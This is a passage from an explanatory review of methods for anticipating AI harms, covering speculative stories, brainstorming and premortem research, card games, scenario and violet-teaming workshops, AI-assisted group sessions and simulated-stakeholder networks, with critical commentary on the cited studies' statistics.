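A second experiment, reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used calmer stories and more willing readers. The stories were about consumer health products. The 45 participants, mainly students and professionals in technical fields, already had some interest or coursework in AI ethics and model cards.

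A language model makes each story by simulating a scene between the person who uses the system and the person it affects, while tracking what the software displays and how the situation changes. It then condenses the record into about five sentences. In one story, software examines a student's face before a video call with a therapist and reports a low risk of depression. The student is hiding suicidal thoughts behind a smile. The therapist trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and gives advice on managing time. In another, software marks a construction worker as likely to develop diabetes because he takes few steps, although he does heavy work all day. His doctor orders tests he doesn't need.

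Zhao and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups of 15:

- The first group saw no stories apart from the examples in an introductory talk.
- The second read two stories about one product, one in which it helps somebody and one in which it does harm.
- The third explored such stories for about 15 minutes with a simulated panel, in which a language model played a moderator and two experts. Participants could ask questions and give opinions.

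Everyone then wrote part of a model card, including at least two good and two bad uses of the system. Two people sorted the harms into types from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44). The researchers measured breadth with Shannon entropy, which rises as the harms spread more evenly over more types.

| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
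| Length of session in minutes | 30–45 | 40–50 | 45–55 |
| Harms listed by the group | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

The groups listed similar numbers of harms, so the stories mainly changed what people wrote about. In the sticky stories experiment, the lists also got longer. The difference may be because everyone in this study had to describe at least two bad uses.

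The results are weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people who engaged with stories spread their answers over all 17 types of harm, while 79.1% of the other group's answers concerned privacy and well-being. In the full results, that 79.1% also includes loss of a service or benefit. Privacy violations and damage to health or well-being make up only 55%. Only the group with the panel covered all 17 types, while people who just read the stories covered ten.

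The number 17 is also less impressive than it looks. The 17 appear to be all the categories, out of the taxonomy's 20, that at least one participant mentioned. Four of them came up only once in the panel group, so sorting a few answers slightly differently would have changed the total.

Zhao and colleagues report that all the differences in entropy were highly significant, with t values between 319 and 686. A t value measures the size of a difference relative to its random variation, and values that large are not credible for 45 people. The researchers resampled their data many times and then seem to have tested the resamples as if each were new data. With enough resamples, that method makes any difference significant. The entropy figures themselves are correct, but these tests don't show how much they might change with another 45 people.

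Comparing the first two groups is the fairest test of the stories alone. The group that read two stories came up with three more types of harm than the first group, and the three most common types made up 61% of its harms, compared with 79% in the first group. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the stories, because both groups that read them also saw five extra slides on using stories to think about harms. The stories seem to have had a real but modest effect, smaller than that of adding the panel.

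The panel may have directly supplied some of the harms its group listed. A supplementary test, in which language models played 150 participants, provides slight evidence of this. The researchers gave one group a transcript of a panel discussing risks such as privacy violations and cultural bias. That group listed 34 cultural harms, and the other two groups listed none. Zhao and colleagues treat the simulation as support for the human results, but it also shows how easily a topic from a discussion can end up in a list of harms. In the human study, cultural harms also appeared only in the panel group, and just twice.

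The paper also quotes participants who said the stories had drawn their attention to risks they usually ignore. However, the participant numbers on those quotations all belong to people whom the paper lists in the group without stories. The numbering probably contains an error, but until someone corrects it, the quotations are not much use as evidence.

### Do dramatic stories distort judgement?

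Nahar and colleagues chose severe stories partly because research shows that people judge risks by the emotional weight of the outcome. The same research is a reason to worry that the stories could distort a team's sense of how common different harms are. A team that has just read about a man trapped in a lift, a television report and a fine of millions may think such disasters are common. It could then spend its time on a rare accident and neglect a less dramatic harm that happens every week.

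In Nahar and colleagues' own data, GPT-4o judged 89% of the sticky stories relevant to the application, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. The researchers also say that some of the stories were too dramatic for readers to relate to.

That is acceptable if the stories only have to start people thinking, because an irrelevant story wastes a minute or two. It is also a poor measure of the problem, since a story can be about exactly the right product and still describe something that will almost never happen. Nobody rated how likely the events in the sticky stories were, or how likely the harms were that people listed after reading them, so the objection remains untested. Such ratings would not have been difficult to collect, as Wu and colleagues did so for AI LEGO.

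Telling readers that a story is invented may not help much. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found in online experiments that false stories still had a substantial effect on people's beliefs, while false numbers had little or none. ECONtribute's summary for general readers, *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), adds that the effect is particularly strong when the false information is part of an emotional story. These experiments were not about AI harms, and readers who know from the start that a story is fiction may be more careful than those who learn it later. But if people do remember stories for longer, they could also keep a mistaken idea of how often something happens.

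However, six of the 29 practitioners reacted badly to at least one story, so they were not accepting everything they read. One participant found a story a little hard to believe, but connected it with harassment they had experienced themselves. An unlikely story may still help practitioners list harms if it brings a realistic one to mind.

Nahar and colleagues also warn that dramatic stories may hide slow harms that build up from many small events, and that readers may stop responding after seeing enough such stories. They suggest getting people's attention with a strong story, then following it with a more careful analysis that doesn't depend on drama. Another concern is that a language model may reproduce stereotypes when it chooses a story's victims, or keep choosing groups that already appear in the news. Their procedure varies the stakeholders and demographic details to reduce this,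 but they expect it to solve only part of the problem and recommend involving the communities that the stories describe.

The healthcare stories suggest that less drama might be enough. A patient who has unnecessary tests is a believable victim, and readers can see what went wrong without a dramatic event such as the arrival of a camera crew. But no one has compared calm and dramatic stories on the same readers. Zhao and colleagues' participants were already interested in the subject, whereas Nahar and colleagues wrote for reluctant engineers, who might have skimmed a story about unnecessary blood tests.

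A team can limit the distortion by asking which circumstances made the failure in a story possible, as Tang and colleagues suggest doing for incidents. In the lift story, the model treats low use as low need. The shareholder meeting, the television report and the fine only make the story memorable. Once the team has seen this, it can run the model on last year's records to find out how long the accessible lifts would have gone without repairs.

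## Group sessions: brainstorming, premortems, card games and scenario workshops

Farsight and the sticky stories help one person at a time, but teams also look for harms together, in meetings and workshops. A group knows more than any of its members. For example, the engineer who built the lift scheduler knows what it measures, and the building manager knows which tenants complain. But talking to each other may not help them find more harms, because a group that talks usually comes up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart.

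### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Alex Osborn recommended brainstorming in an influential 1957 book. His rules were to aim for as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticise nothing. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in such a group as alone. In 1958, three psychologists compared brainstorming groups of four with "nominal groups", in which four people work separately and the researchers pool their lists and delete the duplicates. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas.

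Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 comparisons of this kind. The nominal groups did better in 18. The other four, which all used groups of two people, found no difference.

To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments. In the last, 60 students in groups of four had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany, speaking into microphones. Some groups sat together and talked. In others, the members sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when one of the other three was speaking. The researchers told some of these students to speak only when all the lights were off, and told others to ignore the lights.

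| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing nobody | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut people's output by more than half, even when they could not hear the others. The talking groups spoke for only 73% of the session, so they did not run short of time. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which stops them from developing new ones. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap is large and is consistent with the earlier experiments.

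Fear of judgement is the other usual explanation for why groups do badly, and the evidence for it is mixed. In one experiment, students working alone averaged 47 ideas per topic, while others who believed that judges were listening or that a psychology class would watch the recording averaged 26. Fear therefore reduces output, but if it also explained the poor performance of groups, a threat of outside judgement should reduce output less in groups than among people working alone, because group members already fear one another's judgement. Diehl and Stroebe tested this with 16 groups and found no significant difference. They doubt that fear is a major cause, although a test with so few groups could easily have missed an effect.

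The participants in these experiments were students working with other students, and they were told not to criticise. An engineer whose manager has already announced the launch date has more to lose by describing how the product could hurt someone, so the problem may be worse in a company than it was in the experiments.

People might also try less hard when nobody can tell who contributed what. Students produced more when they expected the researchers to assess them individually (32 ideas per talking group, up from 24), but nominal groups under the same instructions produced 84. Raters scored the ideas for originality and feasibility. The nominal groups' additional ideas were no worse on average, and these groups had between six and 13 good ideas each, compared with two or three for the talking groups.

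### Writing first and talking later

The simplest remedy is to have everyone write a list before anyone speaks. Nobody has to wait for a turn, and a junior member can write down an awkward idea before hearing what the manager thinks. Taking turns in a fixed order also helps. Diehl and Stroebe cite an experiment in which groups produced more ideas when each member had to speak in turn or say "pass", perhaps because it was then obvious who had nothing to offer. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* recommends electronic brainstorming, in which people type their ideas into linked computers.

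*AI Safety*, from the Northwestern University research centre CASMI, describes a workshop for practitioners from medicine, law and journalism. Participants first worked individually, listing as many benefits and harms of AI in their field as they could. They then grouped similar ideas, placed them on a map by the size of their impact, and reworded the most important ones as questions beginning "How might we...?"

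In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl conclude that even the most successful remedies have only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone, and that people still believe in group discussion because of an "illusion of group effectivity". On this evidence, a team that only wants a long list of harms could ask its members to write ideas separately and email them in.

However, the experiments may be a poor guide to harm identification in one respect. The students all knew roughly the same things about unemployment, so they had little to learn from each other. In the lift company, the engineer cannot foresee that the accessible lift might be neglected until someone mentions that the building has only one, and the building manager cannot foresee it without knowing how the ranking works. They could each list possible harms first, then explain their entries to each other in the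 meeting.

### The premortem

Psychologist Gary Klein's premortem puts the writing stage into a simple story. A postmortem finds out why a patient died. In a premortem, the team imagines at the start of a project that the patient is already dead. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary review, in which people discuss what *might* go wrong. In a premortem they explain what *did*. The online review *The premortem* gives the steps:

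1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

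In the third step, nobody has to wait for a turn. The second step makes criticism polite, because naming a weakness is part of the exercise. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

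Descriptions of the premortem often include the claim that it makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein writes that they found a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". *The premortem* compares this with the original study, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so "correctly" is Klein's addition.

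Later experiments, which *The premortem* also summarises, tested the whole method. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a university's plan for a flu lockdown in one of five ways. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lowering confidence is useful if teams tend to be overconfident, but it does not show that anyone found a new problem.

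Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring that. They randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the serious problems that the real project had missed.

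That is the best evidence for the premortem, because the teams' answers could be checked against events. But it does not isolate the effect of imagining failure. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they also wrote alone before they talked, which would probably have helped a brainstorming team too. Giving both sets of teams the same few minutes of silent writing would separate the two effects.

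Premortems may also lead people to blame the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people in total made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding. But they tended to blame failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These people worked alone on personal goals, so a project team might behave differently. A team can guard against the problem by asking what it could have done to prevent each cause on its list.

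None of these experiments was about AI, and a team that uses the method to find harms should change the wording. Klein's examples are problems for the project itself, such as slow software or a forgotten corporate review. An engineer who hears that the lift scheduler "has failed" will probably write about faulty sensors or an overspent budget. The leader could instead say that the scheduler has met every target for a year, but the company has had to switch it off because of what it did to somebody in one of the buildings. This wording rules out malfunctions, so everyone has to think about a person who was harmed.

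### Judgment Call and other card games

In Judgment Call, a card game that Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy published in 2019, teams write imaginary reviews of a product from the point of view of the people it affects. The reviews can be good or bad, and the players discuss why someone would react that way. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, give the example of a one-star review from a user whose privacy the product has invaded.

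For the lift scheduler, the maintenance manager might give five stars because the lobby queues have gone. A carer visiting a sixth-floor tenant might give one star because she has had to carry the shopping up the stairs for three weeks. Both reviews could be accurate. A good average rating would hide the carer's problem, just as an average repair delay would.

The format makes the subject easier to approach for people who dislike forms, because most people know how to write an angry review. It also makes the players name a stakeholder before naming a harm, as Farsight's tree does. Its main limitation is that a review covers what one person notices about a product. Few people would write a review about a harm that affects each person in a city only slightly, or about a harm whose cause they can't see. A tenant whose lift is always broken, for example, may not know that software decides when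 to repair it.

A more general objection to such games is that they are hypothetical, so people may enjoy inventing reviews and then build the product as planned. The data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed had already received training and coaching, which changed little about their work. Teams could at least connect the game to the project by playing it about their own product and assigning each bad review to someone who must answer it.

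There is little evidence on whether group sessions work. Govers and colleagues found few studies of how structured brainstorming could help assess AI's impacts. They note that Judgment Call and similar activities help teams see risks and dilemmas but don't cover the safeguards that a full assessment needs. They also cite *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (2023), which calls for researchers to test how well structured methods work in practice. A useful test would be to check whether anything in the product had changed some months after a session.

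### Scenarios written by practitioners and the public

A scenario is longer than a review and has a setting, characters and a series of events. The writer has to explain how the harm comes about, which a one-line entry like "loss of trust" does not require. Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos have proposed writing scenarios to improve assessments of systemic risk, meaning risk to society as a whole.

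In the second exercise at CASMI's workshop, the practitioners wrote scenarios with technologists. Each field covered generative AI, prediction software and recommendation software. The groups then criticised each other's work. The doctors' group wrote about tiered medical services and skewed professional advancement. The journalists wrote about false news and information specialised for profit. The lawyers wrote about a decline in the quality of legal services and a "digital twin" that takes somebody's place.

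Several of these are harms to a profession or an institution, which rarely appear on model cards. Insiders are well placed to think of them, but they may pay more attention to their own profession than to patients or clients. CASMI believes the workshop validated the scenario exercise, although nobody compared the exercise with another method. Speakers had also framed the discussion with talks on harm, so the ideas did not come from the practitioners alone.

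*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 Americans, recruited to cover a range of ages and ethnic groups. The online survey took about 25 minutes. Each person read descriptions of a present-day AI and a much more capable one five to ten years away, and chose the task they thought it would change most. They then described what would happen if the AI failed at this task or if somebody misused it, and which groups would suffer most. Further questions covered the harms and benefits of *not* building it and, finally, whether anyone should build it.

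Mun and colleagues report that the answers complemented experts' taxonomies. People raised distrust of AI and of institutions, for example, and the need for rules to protect mental health. They were also more interested than the industry is in uses for everyday life and for society. Their answers to the questions about not building the AI were a better predictor of whether they wanted it built than their views on the harms of building it. An assessment form that covers only a product's harms would miss people's views on not building it.

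Like AHA!'s vignettes, the survey would miss the neglect of the accessible lift, because its questions are about failure and misuse. The two projects also don't show whether professionals or the public foresee more harms, because CASMI's practitioners spent a workshop on their own fields, while Mun and colleagues' participants spent less than half an hour on a task of their choice.

### The Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

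Govers and colleagues reviewed 30 methods that governments, the United Nations and companies use to think about the future. They chose the Futures Wheel, for working outwards to effects on society, and Empathy Mapping, for looking closely at one person, because the two suit AI products and complement each other.

To make a Futures Wheel, the group writes a trend in the middle of a board and asks what would happen next if it occurred. The answers form a ring around the centre. The group then asks the same question about each answer to make a second ring, and once more to make a third. For the lift scheduler, one line through the rings might be:

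- **Centre:** Most property companies schedule lift repairs by usage.
- **First ring:** Lifts that few people use wait longer for repairs.
- **Second ring:** People who depend on these lifts look for jobs and homes in other buildings.
- **Third ring:** Owners see little demand for accessible lifts and install fewer of them.

The last entry is a harm to people who have never been near the company's buildings, and it would be hard to find by examining the scheduler's parts. But each further consequence is less likely. If each step has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the third-ring consequence has only about a 22% chance of happening.

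The original method also has a "rule of unanimity", under which the group adds an impact only if everybody finds it plausible. This keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it could also keep out a harm that only one person has the experience to recognise. A team looking for unexpected harms would do better to put disputed entries on the board with a question mark.

To make an Empathy Map, the group chooses a stakeholder and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. In Govers and colleagues' version, the group makes two maps, one for a person they relate to easily and one for the person they relate to least. The employee who needs the accessible lift might *hear* colleagues say that the lifts have been much better lately, and *do* his shopping before work in case he can't get out at lunchtime. These details can help the group find harms that "late repairs" does not suggest,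 such as his having to plan every day around the lift. The group is still guessing about his life and may fill the map with stereotypes, so asking him would be more reliable.

### Designing an AI assistant for the group

Govers and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model would help groups using these methods. They first held five 105-minute design workshops with a total of 28 researchers, students and private-sector workers. At least two people in each group had a background in computer science. The groups imagined that they worked for a company making Salieri, a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, and put their ideas on a shared digital board.

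The first two groups had no AI and described what they would want from one. They asked for a team member to contribute new ideas, an expert to refine the ideas already on the board, and an assistant to sort the notes. The researchers built all three with GPT-4.1. Every few minutes, the "team member" announced that it had an idea and added a note to the board.

Three more groups tried this version and disliked the interruptions. One participant called them "patronising", and others complained that the discussion stopped while everyone read the text. The groups still liked having their notes sorted, and found the expert useful later, when they were stuck. So in the final version the AI responded only when somebody clicked a button. It could give a hint of three to five words about an area the group had not covered, suggest a complete risk in about ten words, sort the notes into clusters, or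 look up related entries in the AI Incident Database.

### Ten workshops, with and without AI

The researchers tested the final version in ten workshops with 54 new participants. Six groups worked on the chatbot: two used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two had a blank board. In each pair, one group had the AI and the other did not. The other four groups worked on a medical system that monitors patients' kidneys and helps allocate transplants. They used the Futures Wheel or Empathy Mapping, again with and without the AI.

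All the groups first listed impacts, then sorted them into benefits and risks and added related ones, and finally proposed ways to reduce the risks. Five raters scored each item. The researchers recruited the raters online from people who work in law or AI engineering and use AI at least three times a week.

| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
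| People taking part | 14 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Benefits listed | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks listed | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations listed | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Likelihood of risks (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 4.88 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Specific to this use (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

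For the chatbot, groups with AI produced 48% more items in total. The risks they identified were no more novel, but raters scored them significantly higher for plausibility, likelihood and severity, though by less than half a point on each scale. Among the quality ratings, the plausibility of mitigations rose most, from 3.31 to 3.94.

For the kidney system, the AI made little difference to quality. With AI, the risks were somewhat more specific to the system and the mitigations slightly more effective (3.85, up from 3.68), but the benefits were less specific. Govers and colleagues write that groups with AI produced 22% more items, but the counts they report (138 with AI, 98 without) show an increase of 41%.

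AI had a small effect at best on the number of harms the groups listed. The headline totals are misleading on this point because most of the additional items were benefits and mitigations. The chatbot groups with AI listed only 20% more risks than those without, and the kidney groups only 10% more. The groups also differed in size. With AI, the number of risks per person rose from 5.7 to 6.4 for the chatbot and fell from 3.8 to 3.3 for the kidney system. These per-person figures are a little unfair to the larger groups, since Diehl and Stroebe's experiments suggest that bigger talking groups do not produce proportionally more ideas.

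The AI directly generated fewer than 25% of the ideas. If that held for the chatbot groups, people with AI still produced at least 180 items of their own, compared with 163 in the groups without it. The AI's risks were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people's were more often about society and the long term. Developers' model cards might lead one to fear the opposite. This difference is a reason to let people list risks before the AI does.

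The small number of groups limits how far the differences can be trusted. Each combination of product, method and AI use had only one group, so the chatbot result compares three groups with three others, and the kidney result compares two with two. One talkative or well-informed group could explain much of the gap. The significance tests do not account for this, because the model that Govers and colleagues describe includes the method and the use of AI, but not which group an idea came from. It therefore seems to treat ideas from the same conversation as independent.

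Govers and colleagues think the AI helped less with the kidney system because the groups lacked the medical knowledge to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, since these groups ran out of ideas sooner. But the raters were also lawyers and engineers, and might not have recognised a good point about transplants. The workshops also used GPT-4.1, in the summer of 2025, and today's models are far better at medicine. To find out whether AI would help its own staff, a hospital would have to repeat the comparison with a current model and kidney specialists.

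### More confident, less anxious

Using AI also changed how people felt after working on the chatbot. AI users rated their anxiety about being responsible for the chatbot at 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the others. They were more confident that they could carry out a risk assessment (3.8 against 3.0) and more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.7 against 2.0). For the kidney system, none of these ratings differed significantly between the two groups.

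The researchers count this as an improvement. It may help people who find the subject overwhelming, like the Farsight users who disliked reading about harms they could not prevent. But these groups were more willing to recommend the product even though they had listed more risks, and more plausible ones, perhaps because they had also listed more mitigations and over twice as many benefits. The premortem aims for the opposite effect, at least until the team has worked out its solutions. Which effect is better depends on whether the team was too worried or too relaxed to begin with, and neither experiment measured that.

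### Comparing the methods

Govers and colleagues say that the structured methods had a clear advantage over the blank board. Their ratings support this for Empathy Mapping, but hardly for the Futures Wheel. (The chatbot numbers below appear to include the design workshops.)

| | Chatbot: risks | Plausibility | Severity | Kidneys: risks | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank board | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | – | – | – |
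| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 54 | 3.71 | 3.30 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 14 | 3.79 | 3.95 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 14 | 3.68 | 3.88 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 6 | 2.72 | 3.52 |

For the chatbot, raters found the risks from every ring of the wheel less plausible than those from the blank board, but slightly more severe. For both products, plausibility fell with each successive ring, as expected when each consequence depends on the one before it. For the kidney system, the wheel produced fewer risks than Empathy Mapping, but more severe ones. Imagining one user may have worked well for the chatbot because a companion is a personal product, whereas transplant decisions affect everyone on the waiting list. With so few groups, this explanation is only a guess. Teams that have time for both methods have good reason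 to use them.

### When the AI should speak

Govers and colleagues recommend when the AI should contribute, based on participants' comments and their use of the tool. While people are still producing ideas, the AI should wait until someone asks, then offer a hint about a neglected area or check a fact, leaving the ideas to the group. It can step in uninvited if the group is stuck on one theme or has fallen silent. Once the group starts sorting the ideas, the AI can do much of the work by merging duplicates and pointing out themes with few entries. At the end, when time is short, it can propose mitigations and an occasional "wild card" to restart discussion.

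This fits the research on waiting for turns, since an AI that interrupts is one more speaker to wait for. One participant described the opposite problem, saying that the group became less critical of the tool's output under time pressure. Late help is therefore more welcome, but people may check it less. A seed list written by simulated stakeholders goes against this advice, because the group sees the risks the AI listed before thinking of any itself.

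Govers and colleagues write that AI works better when it waits for a request than when it volunteers ideas. This advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on what people said they preferred. Only the three design groups, not the test workshops, used the version that volunteered ideas. People can dislike an interruption and still get a useful idea from it. To learn which version helps people find more harms, researchers would have to give the two versions to similar groups and count the harms each group identified.

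Participants were more enthusiastic about giving the AI chores. They wanted it to take notes, transcribe speech and put the notes on the board. This might increase the number of harms found more than another source of ideas would. If software could record everyone's ideas at once, for instance from separate microphones, nobody would have to wait for a turn.

### Violet teaming

Another difficulty for groups that look for misuse is that people may not want to describe how their own project could help a criminal. Violet teaming combines red-teaming with a blue team's work defending the system, and adds the people and institutions around the technology. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first workshop to try it.

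The subject was AI for biosurveillance, which means monitoring people and the environment for germs of every kind, including unknown ones. The organisers put experts into groups of four or five. As far as possible, each group had a biosurveillance researcher, a technical developer, somebody who had run government programmes and a security specialist. A moderator took notes. The groups then worked through three sessions of about an hour each, with a different role in each one:

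1. As advisers to the US Department of Defense, they proposed the AI capability that would help biosurveillance most.
2. As a well-funded group planning an attack, they decided whether this capability would be worth acquiring.
3. As government managers, they planned how to introduce the capability while dealing with the misuses they had found.

The groups kept the same imaginary technology throughout. Batalis and colleagues believe this made people more candid in the second session, because they knew they would have a chance to fix whatever they found. Starting with the benefits also gave them a reason to look for solutions instead of dismissing the idea.

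In the second session, the groups tried to plan an attack and unexpectedly found that this particular technology would make it slower and more complicated. The usual worry about AI in biology is that it could help somebody design a more dangerous germ. Here, an attacker would gain more by feeding the system false data, so that a flood of false alarms hid a real attack or destroyed trust in the system. Asking whether an attacker would bother to use the technology seems to have helped, because it made the groups compare it with simpler alternatives, a comparison most lists of misuses omit.

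One group worried that an intruder could make the system show a false laboratory result, which computer security cannot completely rule out. The group chose a simple safeguard, which was to telephone the laboratory before acting on any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts pointed out that a proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group changed its plan.

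A company could run the same three sessions on an ordinary product. In the second session, the lift team might play a landlord who wants to empty a block, and would find that he only has to leave the block's low ranking unchanged. This could help with the shortage of malicious uses on developers' lists. But the second session covers only deliberate misuse, so a harm like the neglect of the accessible lift has no obvious place in the exercise unless somebody raises it while planning the introduction.

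The pilot shows that a group of experts can complete the three sessions in a day and come up with specific, unexpected ideas. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that the format produced those ideas. The same experts might have thought of false alarms and telephone calls in an ordinary discussion. The organisers also judged the results themselves and did not count the ideas. The claim about candour is the easiest to test. Organisers could tell half the groups about the third session in advance and the other half only afterwards. If Batalis and colleagues are right, the groups told in advance should list more misuses.

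## Simulated stakeholders as a source of starting ideas

A group that starts with a blank board often spends its first minutes writing down what everybody already knows. An organiser can avoid this by handing out a seed list, a set of risks to read before brainstorming. Govers and colleagues note that some teams already get such lists from language models, though hardly anyone has tested how well this works. A model can write a hundred risks in a minute, but many will be common ones. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried to get less common risks by having a model play many stakeholders and pass their risks around a network.

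### How much language models repeat themselves

The most detailed measurements come from product design. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. Possible customers preferred GPT-4's ideas, which took 35 of the top 40 places. But GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike. The researchers turned each idea into an embedding and defined diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs:

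| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, mixed | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o playing randomly chosen people | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

GPT-4o repeated itself most when it wrote each idea in a new session, presumably because the new session did not include its earlier suggestions. Ten colleagues who separately ask the same chatbot for one harm may therefore get nearly the same answer.

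These models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones have the same tendency. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for common objects. With ordinary prompts, all three produced less varied work than people did. Mixing models may not always help, since *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that different models' ideas resemble one another. Better prompts can help a lot, though. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, combined two prompting strategies, one of which made the model reason in steps, and got more varied ideas than people produced.

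Lists of risks show a similar pattern. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026), Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini fill in a Futures Wheel 30 times for each of four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted death. In each run, the model played six participants with one-word attitudes such as "alarmed" or "curious". The share of risks under each broad theme hardly changed between runs, and the number of different risks stopped growing after about 20 runs. Environmental harms were almost entirely absent, as they were when the researchers tried Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.

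Asking a model to play more detailed personas only sometimes makes its ideas more varied. It did so for GPT-4o's product ideas, but when Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on business ideas, they found that random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons. Adding a Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt had little effect, and eccentric characters such as Martians produced ideas unlike the students' but similar to each other. A persona may work best when it has a need relevant to the task, like that of a nursing student who works night shifts. All of a product's stakeholders have such needs, so the hard part is finding the less obvious ones.

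### From five roles to a network

Zhou and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. The organiser describes the product and gives the language model five general roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator.
2. The model plays each role and names other stakeholders who affect the product or are affected by it. It then plays those stakeholders and names more. The software merges similar roles and stops when no new ones appear or it reaches a set limit. Researchers call this "snowballing".
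3. The software draws an arrow from each stakeholder to those it named. It removes the weakest arrows and breaks any loops, so that ideas travel in one direction.
4. The model writes risks as each stakeholder, after reading the risks from stakeholders whose arrows point to that one.
5. The software ranks each risk by adding up scores for the stakeholders who raised it. A stakeholder's score depends on its position in the network.

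Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of arranging the arrows between stakeholders: a hierarchy, random links and a small-world network. In a small-world network, most links join members of the same cluster, but a few reach other clusters, so a short chain connects almost any two members. In many friendship networks, for example, most of a person's friends know each other, but one may have moved abroad and made friends there. The researchers expected each cluster of stakeholders to work out its concerns in detail before the links between clusters spread them.

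The score that produced the most novel lists was betweenness centrality, which measures how often a stakeholder lies on the shortest route between two others. Suppose a network for the lift scheduler has only five members. The engineer, the dispatcher and the building manager all know each other. The manager also knows a tenant, who knows a carer. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, the scores are:

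| Stakeholder | Direct links | Pairs whose shortest route passes through them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2 | 0 |
| Dispatcher | 2 | 0 |
| Building manager | 3 | 4 |
| Tenant | 2 | 3 |
| Carer | 1 | 0 |

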